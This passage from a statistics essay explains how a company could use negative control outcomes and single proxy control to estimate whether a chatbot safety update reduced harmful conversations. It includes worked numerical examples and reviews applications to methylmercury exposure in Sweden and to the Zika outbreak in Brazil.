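OHDSI responds that nobody can know all the hidden causes of an outcome, so looking for a perfectly matched control is hopeless. It recommends using 50 to 100 varied controls in the hope that they cover the relevant biases. Schuemie and colleagues checked their 2018 method by leaving out each control in turn and calibrating it with the others. The results were good, but this test shows only that the controls resemble one another. The outcome of interest could still differ from all of them.

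Simulations suggest that calibration works much better when the controls share the outcome's confounding. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, created data with a hidden confounder, so that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to between 79% and 91% when the confounder also affected the controls, but to only 36% when it did not. With the unsuitable controls, calibration barely widened the intervals, so an analyst would have had little warning that most of them missed the true effect. Using 30 suitable controls instead of five improved coverage by only 5 or 6 percentage points.

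### A set of controls for usage logs

For a model update, a company could measure dozens of rates from the start of each person's first conversation in each period, before the model replies:

| Type of control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Time and device | The conversation begins after midnight; the user is on a phone |
| Topic of the first message | Homework; tax; a medical symptom; a relationship |
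| Signs of distress in the first message | Insomnia; debt; bereavement; an eating disorder |
| Other labels from the same grader | Abuse; threats; sexual content |

OHDSI's criteria for choosing controls in drug studies carry over fairly easily to usage logs. Each control should be unaffected by the safety change and common enough to measure. Controls should not duplicate one another, so conversations after midnight and after 1 a.m. should not count as two. Each control should also have some potential for bias. The distribution of last digits in account numbers, for example, would hardly change between periods, and using many such controls would make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

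Some controls may be invalid, for example because the update changes which users come back. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) addresses calibration with controls that are only partly valid. Schuemie and colleagues argued in 2014 that a few invalid controls in a large set should not change the results much. But a model update could affect many controls in the same way, and the analyst would then mistake part of the update's real effect for bias.

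Exchangeability is harder to achieve. OpenAI's October figures concern very small groups of users, and the rate of harm in such a group could vary much more than the share of messages about homework. Estimating σ from controls that are mostly common topics would then give a value that is too low and intervals that are too narrow. Rare signs of distress, scored by the same grader, are probably better controls, although they need far more data.

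The company could also use the harm rate itself, by comparing pairs of earlier periods with no safety change between them. Schuemie and colleagues did something similar in 2014, keeping the outcome the same and changing the drug. However, 50 separate pairs of weeks would take almost two years, and few chatbots go that long without an update. These comparisons would also miss any bias from changes that tend to come with a launch, such as a new grader or many curious new users.

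## Identifying the effect from a single control

Subtraction, proportional scaling and empirical calibration all require an assumption about how bias in the control relates to bias in the harm rate. Logs from the before period record both W and untreated harm for the same conversations, so an analyst can estimate directly how the two are related. The analyst can then use W in the after period to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the safety change.

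Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *The Control Outcome Calibration Approach for Causal Inference With Unobserved Confounding*, proposed treating the control, W, as a noisy reading of the untreated outcome, Y0. Control outcome calibration needs only one control and is a different method from empirical calibration, despite the similar name. Except for yes-or-no outcomes, the original version assumed that the treatment changed everyone's outcome by the same amount. Park, Richardson and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024) removed that assumption in *Single proxy control*.

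Park and colleagues compare the task to filling in missing data. In a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, some teachers' assessments were missing, and teachers may have been less likely to respond about certain children. But every child had a parent's report. Researchers can use the children with both records to see how parents' reports relate to teachers' assessments, which helps them estimate the missing assessments. In usage logs, Y0 is missing for every conversation in the after period, and W corresponds to the parent's report.

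### What the control has to satisfy

The method makes four assumptions about the control. X stands for any recorded characteristics, such as the purpose of the conversation.

| Assumption | Formal statement | Meaning in usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on W | W would be the same with or without the safety change | The new model cannot alter the control |
| Relevance | W and Y0 are related, given X | W differs between conversations that would be harmful and those that would not |
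| Screening-off | W is independent of A, given Y0 and X | Among conversations with the same untreated outcome and the same X, W has the same distribution in both periods |
| Overlap | Every combination of Y0 and X in the after period can also occur in the before period | The old logs contain examples of every kind of untreated outcome |

An analyst can check relevance in the before period by comparing W between harmful and harmless conversations, but can't check screening-off directly because Y0 is missing in the after period.

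A hidden difference between the periods can bias the harm comparison only by changing Y0, so an analyst who could compare conversations with the same Y0 would face no confounding. For this reason, Tchetgen Tchetgen calls the potential outcomes the "ultimate set of unobserved confounders". Screening-off assumes that holding Y0 fixed also removes all confounding from W. This is stronger than assuming that W and harm share some hidden causes, because it allows W to differ between the periods only as far as Y0 does.

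Suppose W is whether the user's first message mentions hopelessness. The number of conversations that would turn out harmful can change between the periods, but the share of them that open with a mention of hopelessness must stay the same, and so must the share among conversations that would turn out harmless. The earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users does not meet this condition, and the method would estimate its untreated harm rate as −30%, which is impossible.

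### Deriving the formula for yes-or-no harm

When harm is a yes-or-no label, the method reduces to one formula. Let p be the missing quantity, which is the share of after-period conversations that would have been harmful without the safety change. The average of W in the after period is a mixture of its averages in the two kinds of conversation:

E[W | A = 1] = p × E[W | A = 1, Y0 = 1] + (1 − p) × E[W | A = 1, Y0 = 0].

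The logs contain the left-hand side but neither average on the right, since nobody knows which after-period conversations would have been harmful. Screening-off makes those averages the same in both periods, so the analyst can replace A = 1 with A = 0:

E[W | A = 1] = p × E[W | A = 0, Y0 = 1] + (1 − p) × E[W | A = 0, Y0 = 0].

In the before period, the recorded harm, Y, is the untreated outcome:

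E[W | A = 1] = p × E[W | A = 0, Y = 1] + (1 − p) × E[W | A = 0, Y = 0].

Now p is the only unknown. Subtracting the average of W among harmless conversations from both sides gives

E[W | A = 1] − E[W | A = 0, Y = 0] = p × (E[W | A = 0, Y = 1] − E[W | A = 0, Y = 0]),

and dividing by the bracket gives the answer:

**untreated harm rate after = (mean W after − mean W before among harmless) / (mean W before among harmful − mean W before among harmless)**

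The division is possible only if W differs between harmful and harmless conversations, which is the relevance assumption. W can be a yes-or-no label, a count or a severity score, and the formula uses its averages in the same way.

### A case where the formula works

In both periods of this invented case, W occurs in 40% of conversations that would be harmful without the safety change and 10% of those that would be harmless. The table shows 1,000 conversations from each period.

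| Outcome without the safety change | Before: conversations | Before: with W | After: conversations | After: with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 80 | 100 (hidden) | 40 (hidden) |
| Harmless | 800 | 80 | 900 (hidden) | 90 (hidden) |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 130 |

The harm rate was 20% before the change, and W fell from 16% to 13%. The formula gives an untreated harm rate of (13 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 10%, which matches the hidden 100 conversations. If the company observes a harm rate of 9% after the change, the effect is a fall of 1 point, or 10% of the untreated rate. The before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 11 points, or 55% of the earlier rate.

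Subtraction and proportional scaling both correct too little here because W changes less than untreated harm does. Subtracting W's 3-point fall predicts an untreated harm rate of 17%, and scaling harm in proportion to W predicts about 16%. But W falls by 0.3 points for each 1-point fall in untreated harm, so its 3-point fall implies a 10-point fall in untreated harm. Data from the before period provide this rate, whereas an analyst using subtraction or scaling has to assume one.

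If the logs record other characteristics, the analyst can apply the formula within each category they define and average the results, weighting each category by its share of after-period traffic. This can also make screening-off more plausible. For example, if more people start using the chatbot for work, hopeless first messages may become less common among harmless conversations overall but not among harmless personal conversations.

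The result also provides a limited check on the assumptions. If W fell to 7%, the formula would give an untreated harm rate of −10%, which is impossible. If chance can't explain such a result, at least one assumption must be wrong. But a result between 0 and 100% only weakly supports the assumptions, because they can fail and still produce a plausible number.

### How much data the formula needs

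Dividing by the gap in W magnifies chance variation. With 10,000 independent conversations per period, the 95% interval for the corrected effect in the invented case runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. The uncorrected estimate, a fall of 11 points, has an interval of about 1 point either side. The company would need roughly 90,000 conversations per period for the interval around an estimated fall of 1 point to exclude zero.

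A weaker control makes the estimate much more sensitive to chance. If W were only 2 percentage points more common in harmful conversations than in others, a chance change of half a point in W would move the estimated untreated harm rate by 25 points.

The method is useless for very rare harms across all traffic. Williams and colleagues recorded unsafe self-harm responses at a rate of 5 per 100,000. Suppose an analyst tried to estimate a rate that low using 200,000 conversations per period and a control that occurred in 40% of harmful and 10% of harmless conversations. The standard error of the estimated untreated rate would be about 300 per 100,000, or 60 times the rate itself. The method could work within a group of conversations where harm is common, such as those on a sensitive topic, provided the company selects them using only what users write before the model replies.

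Bots and colleagues advise analysts to calculate the uncorrected and corrected estimates and test whether they differ. For yes-or-no outcomes, one way to test this is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. With usage logs, an analyst should resample whole users instead of single conversations.

### Errors in the harm labels

The formula is also sensitive to the grader's errors, even if the grader is equally accurate in both periods. Suppose that in the invented case the grader misses a fifth of harmful conversations at random and never flags a harmless one. In the before period, it would flag 160 of the 200 harmful conversations and label the other 40 harmless. W would then occur in 96 of the 840 conversations labeled harmless, or 11.4%, while the rate among flagged conversations would still be 40%.

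The formula now gives an untreated harm rate of 5.5%. The correct rate on the grader's scale is 8%, four-fifths of the true 10%. The recorded harm rate after the change is 7.2%, so the company would conclude that its safety change had increased harm by 1.7 points. The change actually lowered recorded harm by 0.8 points.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold found a similar problem when the outcome is a score. Random errors in the score cause bias because the method uses the outcome to explain W, and errors in an explanatory variable weaken its apparent relation with the variable it explains. In a simple comparison of averages, such errors usually cancel out and cause no bias.

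To fix this, a company could have people label a sample of conversations from before the change and use those labels to measure W among truly harmful and truly harmless conversations. The formula would then return the true 10%. For comparison, the company would also need human labels from after the change to measure the true harm rate in that period.

### Harm scores and the constant-effect assumption

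For harm scored on a scale rather than labelled yes or no, Tchetgen Tchetgen assumed that the treatment changes every outcome by the same amount, ψ. An analyst can then guess ψ and subtract the guess from every after-period score to reconstruct Y0. If the guess is right, the period no longer helps to predict W once the analyst accounts for the reconstructed Y0. The analyst adjusts the guess until this happens, and this adjustment is the "calibration" in the method's name.

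There is a shortcut if the relation is a straight line. Suppose the average of W is 5 plus half the untreated harm score, and the safety change lowers every harm score by 4. In the after period, the untreated score is the recorded score plus 4, so the average of W becomes

5 + 0.5 × (recorded score + 4) = 7 + 0.5 × recorded score.

Regressing W on the recorded score and the period gives a coefficient of 0.5 for the score and 2 for the period. Dividing the period's coefficient by the score's and reversing the sign gives −4, the correct effect.

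A safety change is unlikely to have the same effect on every conversation. Most conversations would have been harmless without it, so it can't lower their scores, but it may prevent serious harm in a few others. Penning de Vries and Groenwold varied how much the effect differed between people while keeping the observed data the same, and found that the method's bias grew in proportion to the variance of the individual effects.

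Bots and colleagues list a constant effect among the method's assumptions, but the formula for yes-or-no harm doesn't require it. Park and colleagues showed that the assumption is also unnecessary for harm scores. They obtained the missing average in two ways, by transforming W and by reweighting the records from before the change.

### The bridge function

A bridge function, b, is a transformation of W whose average equals the untreated outcome at every level of that outcome:

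E[b(W) | Y0 = y] = y for every y.

Y0 is observed in the before period, so the analyst can look for b there. Screening-off means the same b works in the after period, so the average of b(W) in that period equals the unobserved harm rate that would have occurred without the safety change.

In the invented case, b has only two values, b(1) for conversations with W and b(0) for those without. They must average to 1 among harmful conversations and 0 among harmless ones:

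0.4 × b(1) + 0.6 × b(0) = 1

0.1 × b(1) + 0.9 × b(0) = 0

The solution is b(1) = 3 and b(0) = −1/3. In the after period, 13% of conversations have W, so the average is 0.13 × 3 − 0.87 × 1/3, or 10%, the same as the formula gave. Only this average is meaningful, and the values 3 and −1/3 make no sense as predictions for single conversations.

Predicting harm directly from W overestimates the untreated harm rate when harm has become rarer. In the before period, 50% of conversations with W and 14.3% of those without it were harmful. Applying these rates to the after period gives an untreated harm rate of 18.9%, nearly twice the true rate. The before-period rates are too high because a conversation with W is less likely to be harmful when harm is rarer overall. Without the safety change, only 40 of the 130 after-period conversations with W (31%) would have been harmful. The bridge function instead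 uses the share of harmful conversations that have W, which screening-off keeps at 40%.

If W were equal to Y0 plus random error that averages zero, the bridge would be W itself, and its after-period average would equal that of Y0. Otherwise the analyst has to solve for b, and a solution may not exist. For example, if harm has three levels and W is a yes-or-no label, b has only two values to satisfy three equations. The control must distinguish finely enough between outcomes, and completeness is the general form of this requirement. If W has more values than harm does, there may be many bridges, but Park and colleagues proved that they all give the same average.

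### Reweighting by the untreated outcome

An analyst can also reweight the before-period records so that they resemble the after-period traffic. An ordinary propensity score is the probability that a record comes from the treated group, given its recorded characteristics. The extended propensity score also takes Y0 into account:

π(y, x) = P(A = 1 | Y0 = y, X = x).

The analyst weights each before-period record by the odds, ω = π / (1 − π). This resembles the earlier adjustment for conversation purpose, except that the analyst can't count how many after-period records have each value of Y0.

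The control provides the missing information. At each value of W, the weighted number of before-period records must match the number of after-period records. In the invented case, let ω₁ be the weight for harmful conversations and ω₀ the weight for harmless ones. Before the change, the conversations with W comprised 80 harmful and 80 harmless ones, and those without W comprised 120 harmful and 720 harmless ones. The after period has 130 with W and 870 without, so

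80 × ω₁ + 80 × ω₀ = 130

120 × ω₁ + 720 × ω₀ = 870

The solution is ω₁ = 0.5 and ω₀ = 1.125. The 200 harmful conversations then count as 100 and the 800 harmless ones as 900, which again gives an untreated harm rate of 10%.

Overlap matters here for the same reason as when reweighting by purpose. If a kind of severe harm occurred only in the after period, there would be no earlier records of it to give more weight to.

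### Combining the two routes

When harm and the control are both yes-or-no, the bridge and weighting estimates use the same six counts, four from the before period and two from the after period, and give the same answer. They can disagree when harm is a score or the analyst includes many recorded characteristics, because the analyst then usually has to choose a mathematical form, such as a straight line, for b in the bridge estimate or ω in the weighting estimate. Each estimate is correct only if the form chosen for it is right.

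Park and colleagues combine them in a doubly robust estimator, which is correct in large samples if at least one of the two forms is right. It starts with the bridge estimate and adds a correction from the before period, where the analyst can see the bridge's errors:

E[Y0 | A = 1] = (sum of b(W) over after-period records + sum of ω × (Y − b(W)) over before-period records) / number of after-period records.

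If the bridge is right, its errors average zero at every level of harm, so the correction is zero in large samples whatever the weights are. If the bridge is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the bridge's error. For example, using the naive predictions of 50% and 14.3% as the bridge gives an estimate of 18.9%. With the correct weights of 0.5 and 1.125, the weighted errors in the before period add up to −89.3. Dividing by the 1,000 after-period records gives a correction of −8.9 points, which brings the estimate back to 10%.

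| Estimator | What the analyst must get right |
|---|---|
| Bridge function | How to transform W so that its average recovers Y0 |
| Weighting | How the odds of a record coming from the after period depend on Y0 |
| Doubly robust | Either of these |

All three estimators depend on the assumptions about the control. If the safety change affects W, for instance, combining the estimators does not remove the resulting bias.

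Park and colleagues also developed a version that learns both functions with flexible machine-learning methods, so the analyst doesn't have to choose their form. It learns them from one part of the data and applies them to the rest. The estimate depends somewhat on how the data are split, so in their application they repeated the split 500 times and took the median.

### When screening-off could hold for a harm score

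Park and colleagues describe one situation where screening-off holds for a harm score. A single hidden quantity, such as the user's distress, determines the untreated score, and the score always rises with distress, so knowing the score is equivalent to knowing the distress. W can depend on distress in any way and can include random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to the period. Screening-off is harder to justify for a yes-or-no harm label, because it reveals much less about distress than a detailed score does.

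The distributional method of Sofer and colleagues requires the negative control outcome W to rise steadily with its hidden cause, and that cause to have the same distribution as the hidden cause of harm. Single proxy control drops both requirements, but it requires the hidden cause of W to be unrelated to the period given the hidden cause of harm, so neither method is safer in every case.

### Why the result applies only to after-period traffic

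The method estimates what would have happened to after-period traffic without the safety change, so it gives the effect on that traffic. The effect on all traffic also depends on how the change would have affected before-period conversations. That requires the average of Y1 in the before period, which a control that stands in for Y0 doesn't provide.

The two effects can differ considerably. In the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users, the safety change lowered the harm rate by 3 points in the after period, but would have lowered it by 5 points in the before period, when there were more high-risk users.

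Park and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain the effect on all traffic. An analyst could assume a constant effect, which would then be the same in both periods. Or the analyst could find a control that stands in for Y1, learn its relation with harm in the after period, and apply that relation to the before period. Some methods with two controls can estimate both effects.

The formulas also treat the safety change as either on or off. *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* (2023) extends the approach to treatments that vary by degree, which could include the strictness of a filter. According to the paper, using one control instead of two requires stricter assumptions about the confounding.

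### Contaminated fish in Sweden

Tchetgen Tchetgen tried the 2014 method on data from 39 people in Sweden. Twenty-three had eaten fish contaminated with methylmercury at least three times a week for more than three years. The other 16 lived in the Stockholm area and had eaten much less contaminated fish. The outcomes were the amount of mercury in each person's blood, on a logarithmic scale, and the percentage of cells with a particular chromosome abnormality.

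The negative control outcome was a count of other health matters, including asthma, high blood pressure, regular medication, recent X-rays and flu. Contaminated fish was not expected to cause these, but they could reflect general differences in health between the groups.

| Outcome | Uncorrected difference (95% interval) | Corrected difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in blood (log scale) | 2.77 (2.26 to 3.27) | 2.32 (1.36 to 3.28) |
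| Cells with the abnormality (percentage points) | 1.70 (0.43 to 2.97) | 4.14 (0.08 to 8.19) |

The correction hardly changed the result for mercury. For chromosome damage, it more than doubled the estimate but made the interval about three times as wide, so that it nearly includes zero. The corrected and uncorrected estimates did not differ significantly for either outcome in a formal test. For chromosome damage, the interval for that difference ran from −1.40 to 6.28, so the data are compatible with anything from no confounding to a great deal.

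The control also can't account for every hidden cause. Tchetgen Tchetgen warned that another substance in the fish, or a lack of meat in the diet, might have damaged chromosomes without affecting the health count. The data contained no other characteristics to adjust for, and the analysis assumed a constant effect, so it is best read as an illustration of the calculation.

### Zika and birth rates in Brazil

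Park and colleagues used the newer method to study whether the 2015 Zika outbreak in Brazil lowered birth rates. Zika can cause serious brain abnormalities in a fetus, so some people may have avoided pregnancy. They compared 185 municipalities in Pernambuco, a badly affected north-eastern state, with 488 in Rio Grande do Sul, a southern state that was largely unaffected. By late November 2015, Pernambuco had reported 646 of Brazil's 1,248 cases of microcephaly, an abnormally small head.

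The outcome was the number of births per 1,000 people in 2016. The controls were the birth rates in 2013 and 2014, which a Zika outbreak in 2015 could not have affected. Earlier birth rates are clearly relevant to later ones. Screening-off requires that, among municipalities that would have had the same birth rate in 2016 without Zika, knowing the earlier rates would not further help predict which state a municipality is in. The researchers adjusted for population size, population density and the proportion of women.

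| Method | Estimated difference in births per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected comparison | +3.384 |
| Difference-in-differences | −1.041 to −1.156 |
| Single control, doubly robust and machine-learning versions | −1.833 to −2.410 |
| Single control, weighting only | −2.298 to −2.462 |
| Single control, bridge function only | −3.446 to −3.599 |

The uncorrected comparison suggests that Zika raised the birth rate, which is hard to believe. Pernambuco already had more births per person, and every correction reverses the sign. That is good evidence that the uncorrected comparison is confounded, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The weighting and bridge estimates should agree in large samples if both mathematical forms are right, so the gap of about 1 birth per 1,000 between them suggests that at least one form is wrong.

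The single-control estimates are also about twice as large as those from difference-in-differences. The main single-control estimates imply that, without Zika, Pernambuco's birth rate in 2016 would have been 5.2 to 5.8 births per 1,000 higher than Rio Grande do Sul's. If the difference-in-differences estimates involve no other adjustment, they imply that the actual gap was about 4.4 to 4.5 in 2013 and 2014. Part of the larger single-control effect therefore depends on the gap widening by 2016 even without Zika. It might have done so, but it changed by only about 0.1 between 2013 and 2014.

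Park and colleagues added the second year's birth rate as a control and found no significant difference in the estimate. This is limited reassurance, since birth rates from neighbouring years probably share the same faults. Nobody knows the true effect of Zika on these birth rates, so the application can't show how accurate the method is.

A company could use the same kind of control for a chatbot by taking each user's harm rate from the previous month. If a safety change launched on 1 June, W for June's users would be their harm rate in May, and W for April's users would be their harm rate in March. The change could not have affected either rate. New users would have no value for W, so the estimate would cover only people who had also used the chatbot the month before.

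## What completeness adds and what it leaves unprotected

Completeness rules out controls that carry too little information about untreated harm. But a control can easily satisfy completeness and still give an absurd answer if the screening-off assumption fails. Under this assumption, conversations with the same untreated outcome have the same distribution of W in both periods.

### From two categories to a continuous score

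When W and harm are both yes-or-no labels, completeness is the same as the relevance assumption and only requires W to occur at different rates in harmful and harmless conversations.

With more than two levels of harm, a yes-or-no control can miss large changes. Suppose harm is absent, mild or severe:

| Untreated harm | Conversations with W | Share of traffic before | Share of traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
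| None | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Mild | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Severe | 70% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall rate of W | | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Severe harm doubles, but replacing two mild cases with one harmless and one severe case leaves the expected number of conversations with W unchanged, since 40 + 40 equals 10 + 70.

To rule this out, the analyst can put the probability of each level of W in a matrix with one column for each level of harm. Completeness requires the matrix to have full column rank, which means no column is a linear combination of the others. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) gives this condition for a control that stands in for a hidden confounder, and the same algebra applies to untreated harm. W therefore needs at least as many levels as harm does, but having enough levels doesn't guarantee completeness. For example, a three-level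 control fails if its distribution for mild harm is exactly halfway between those for no harm and severe harm.

For a continuous harm score, the condition becomes a statement about functions. For every function g,

if E[g(Y0) | W = w] = 0 at every value w, then g(Y0) = 0.

Here g can represent the proportional change in the number of conversations at each harm score. The left-hand side is then the resulting change in the number of conversations at each value of W. If the condition holds, any change in the distribution of harm scores must change the distribution of W.

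A control fails this test if it responds the same way to different levels of harm. Suppose the typical length of a user's first message depends only on how far the harm score is from 50. Conversations that score 30 and 70 then have first messages of similar length, so the analyst could not tell from length if one kind replaced the other. Vollmer and colleagues prove that completeness fails in cases like this, for example when the hidden variable affects the control only through its square. They also prove that completeness holds when the control is a one-to-one function of the hidden variable plus independent noise from one of many common distributions, including the normal.

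Counting levels doesn't work for continuous variables, but the number of separate measurements still matters. Deaner (2018) says in *Proxy Controls and Panel Data* that it is prudent to have at least as many measurements as hidden quantities, although completeness does not strictly require this. A company that scored harm on separate scales for self-harm and delusions would be unwise to rely on one severity score as its control.

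### Two versions of completeness

The supplement to Park and colleagues' paper contains two versions of the condition, with W and Y0 in opposite roles:

| Condition | Requirement for categories | What it makes unique | Does the effect estimate need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variation in Y0 shows in W | W has at least as many levels as Y0 | The weights, ω | It identifies the weights and helps to guarantee that a bridge exists |
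| Every variation in W shows in Y0 | Y0 has at least as many levels as W | The bridge function, b | No |

The effect estimate does not need a unique bridge because every valid bridge gives the same average. Suppose harm is a yes-or-no label and W records whether the user's first message is calm, upset or desperate:

| First message | Share among harmful | Share among harmless | Share after | One bridge | Another bridge |
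|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20% | 70% | 65% | −0.6 | 0 |
| Upset | 40% | 20% | 22% | 1.4 | −2.5 |
| Desperate | 40% | 10% | 13% | 1.4 | 5 |

Both bridges average 1 among harmful conversations and 0 among harmless ones. In the after period, both average 0.10, so the estimated untreated harm rate is 10% with either bridge. The second bridge's values are more spread out, so its average is more sensitive to chance.

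An analyst may not even need every variation in Y0 to show in W. In the example with three levels of harm, suppose the company scores no harm as 0, mild harm as 1 and severe harm as 2. The rate of W rises by 30 percentage points with each step, so a bridge exists even though W has too few levels for completeness. The bridge correctly gives an average score of 0.25 in both periods. If severe harm instead scored 10, the average would rise from 0.65 to 1.05, and no transformation of W could detect the rise.

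Some methods do not require completeness. In research on missing data, a "shadow variable" is related to the missing value but, given that value, unrelated to whether it is missing. The parents' reports in the Connecticut study of children's mental health are an example. Park and colleagues point out that shadow-variable methods published in 2023 also apply to a single control, where they estimate the effect in the after period. These methods do not require a unique bridge or unique weights either, but they still need the equivalent of screening-off.

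In *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) still assume completeness, along with some mild technical conditions. They use one negative control outcome to test whether one variable affects another, and add a second control for cases where one is not enough.

### What the logs can show about completeness

For yes-or-no labels, the before-period logs can show whether completeness holds. With 200 harmful and 800 harmless conversations, a 30-point gap between the two groups is about eight standard errors. The check is much weaker for rare harms. If the logs contain only ten harmful conversations, the 95% interval for the same gap runs from roughly zero to 60 points, no matter how many harmless conversations there are.

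For continuous scores, the logs generally can't be used to test whether completeness holds. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013), in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity*, show that no useful test of completeness exists under fairly general conditions. A test that wrongly declares completeness at most 5% of the time when completeness fails will also detect it at most 5% of the time when it holds.

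Analysts can't test completeness directly, because for any distribution that satisfies it, there is an almost identical one that violates it. In *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020) still suggest that completeness is commonly satisfied, and they cite other results showing that failures are, in a mathematical sense, rare.

This gives limited reassurance, because a complete control can still be uninformative in practice. Suppose the control W is the untreated harm score, on a 100-point scale, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. This control is complete. Suppose also that the number of conversations rises at some harm scores and falls at others, in a wave that repeats every 40 points. The wave appears in the distribution of W at 29% of its original strength. If it repeats every 20 points, it appears at only 0.7%, and detecting it would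 take a very large sample.

The estimate of the average harm score is stable in this example because the noise averages zero and W itself is a valid bridge. But an analyst who wanted the weights, or the share of conversations above some threshold, could get a very unstable estimate.

### How a weak control magnifies errors

The formula magnifies any movement in W that is unrelated to untreated harm, just as it magnifies chance variation:

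**error in untreated harm rate = unrelated movement in W / gap in W**

With a gap of 0.3, an unrelated movement of 1 percentage point shifts the estimated untreated harm rate by 3.3 points. Chance movements shrink as the company collects more data, but movements with other causes, such as a change in users' working hours, do not.

An error of 3.3 percentage points may be tolerable when a fifth of conversations are harmful, but for a harm that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, the same error is 33 times the true rate. Keeping the error below a tenth of that rate would require unrelated changes in W to stay below 0.003 percentage points, or 3 conversations in 100,000, and few logged quantities are likely to be that stable.

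A stronger control helps only to a limited extent because the gap can't exceed 1. An unrelated movement of 1 percentage point therefore always shifts the estimate by at least 1 percentage point, which is still ten times the rate of a 1-in-1,000 harm.

### A complete control that gives −30%

In the original example of high-risk and low-risk users, the high-risk share falls from 50% to 25%. The share of conversations after midnight (W) falls from 30% to 20%, and untreated harm falls from 20% to 12%.

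In the before period, W occurs in 46% of harmful conversations and 26% of harmless ones. With 10,000 independent conversations, this 20-point gap is about 16 standard errors, so completeness clearly holds. But the formula gives an untreated harm rate of

(20 − 26) / (46 − 26) = −30%.

The company observed a harm rate of 9%, so it would conclude that its safety change had raised harm by 39 percentage points, when the change had actually lowered it by 3 points.

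Screening-off has failed, because W becomes rarer among both harmful and harmless conversations:

| | Before | After, had there been no change (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of harmful conversations | 90% | 75% |
| High-risk share of harmless conversations | 40% | 18% |
| Rate of W among harmful conversations | 46% | 40% |
| Rate of W among harmless conversations | 26% | 17% |

A single harm flag does not identify the user's type. Most high-risk conversations end without harm, and these make up 40% of all harmless conversations in the before period. When high-risk users leave, their harmless conversations disappear too, and W becomes rarer among the harmless conversations that remain. The formula wrongly attributes this fall in W to a fall in untreated harm.

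The error is more dangerous when the formula gives a possible harm rate. Suppose the high-risk share falls only from 50% to 45%. W then falls to 28%, and the formula gives an untreated harm rate of 10%, which looks reasonable, but the true rate is 18.4%. If the safety change prevents a quarter of the harm, the company observes a rate of 13.8% and wrongly concludes that the change increased harm by 38%. The uncorrected comparison, from 20% to 13.8%, would have slightly overstated the benefit, showing a 31% reduction instead of 25%.

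### Why a score can succeed where a flag fails

Screening-off would hold in this example if the untreated outcome revealed the user's type. Suppose the company could record each conversation's risk of harm (36 for high-risk users and 4 for low-risk users) instead of whether harm occurred. W would then occur in 50% of conversations scoring 36 and 10% of those scoring 4, in both periods. If W occurred in 20% of conversations after the change, that would imply that 25% of conversations scored 36, giving the correct average untreated risk of 12.

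This is a simple case of Park and colleagues' model, in which the harm score reveals a single hidden quantity. A yes-or-no flag adds randomness, because two equally distressed users can get different outcomes.

The central assumption of *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* is that the treatment and the hidden confounder completely determine the outcome, with no role for chance. In one example, an engineer with perfect knowledge of a chemical plant's state and the control signal could calculate the amount of product. The outcome can then provide a second source of information about the confounder, alongside W. The method also needs either screening-off or an "informative outcome", which is a form of completeness between the outcome and the hidden confounder.

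An analyst cannot meet the requirement just by counting luck as part of the hidden confounder, for a reason given in a footnote of the paper. W carries no information about the luck, so it is no longer complete for the enlarged confounder. For example, the time of a conversation may help show whether a user is high-risk, but not which of that user's conversations will go wrong.

The two-type example meets the informative-outcome condition, because high-risk users account for 90% of harmful conversations and 40% of harmless ones. The estimate is still −30%, so the lack of a deterministic outcome is enough to make it wrong.

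The paper proves that if a bridge exists and the random part of the outcome never exceeds some limit, the bias can't exceed a multiple of that limit. This bound is useful for small measurement errors but not for harm flags. When a conversation with a 4% chance of harm turns out harmful, its flag differs from its expected value by 0.96, so the bound would allow almost any harm rate.

Simulations give mixed results. The kernel paper added noise to the outcome and found that its two methods still reduced confounding bias. Making the outcome less informative did not always increase the error, partly because the outcome then sometimes depended less on the confounder, which left less bias to remove. Vollmer and colleagues compared the same methods with their own on four simulated datasets with noisy outcomes. The kernel methods generally had larger errors, though the difference was smaller when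 the treatment was yes-or-no, as a safety change is. Vollmer and colleagues caution that the comparison is uneven because the methods rely on different assumptions.

### Rates for users and groups

Averaging over many conversations reduces the role of luck, so a user's harm rate reveals their type better than a single flag does. To see how much this helps, suppose every user in the two-type example has n conversations in each period, and W is the share of them that began after midnight. The analyst uses a straight-line bridge, which multiplies the change in W by the variance of users' harm rates divided by their covariance with W:

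(0.0256 + 0.1344 / n) / 0.032.

The 0.0256 is the variance due to real differences between the two types, and 0.1344 / n is the variance due to luck. Without luck, the multiplier would be 0.8, the correct value.

| Conversations per user | Multiplier | Estimated untreated harm | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −30% | +39 points |
| 10 | 1.22 | 7.8% | +1.2 points |
| 30 | 0.94 | 10.6% | −1.6 points |
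| 100 | 0.84 | 11.6% | −2.6 points |
| No luck | 0.80 | 12% | −3 points |

With ten conversations per user, the estimate is possible but has the wrong sign. Using each user's harm rate in the previous month as the control would give the same figures if users' types don't change.

Few people have 30 sensitive conversations in a month, and heavy users may differ from everyone else. User-level rates hardly help with rare harms, because at 5 harmful responses per 100,000, almost every user has an observed rate of zero, whatever their underlying risk.

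A company could instead calculate rates for larger groups, such as countries or languages. Park and colleagues did this in their Zika study, where each record was a municipality's birth rate. If groups differ only in their share of high-risk users, that share determines both the untreated harm rate and the rate of W, apart from chance. Screening-off is then much more plausible than for single conversations.

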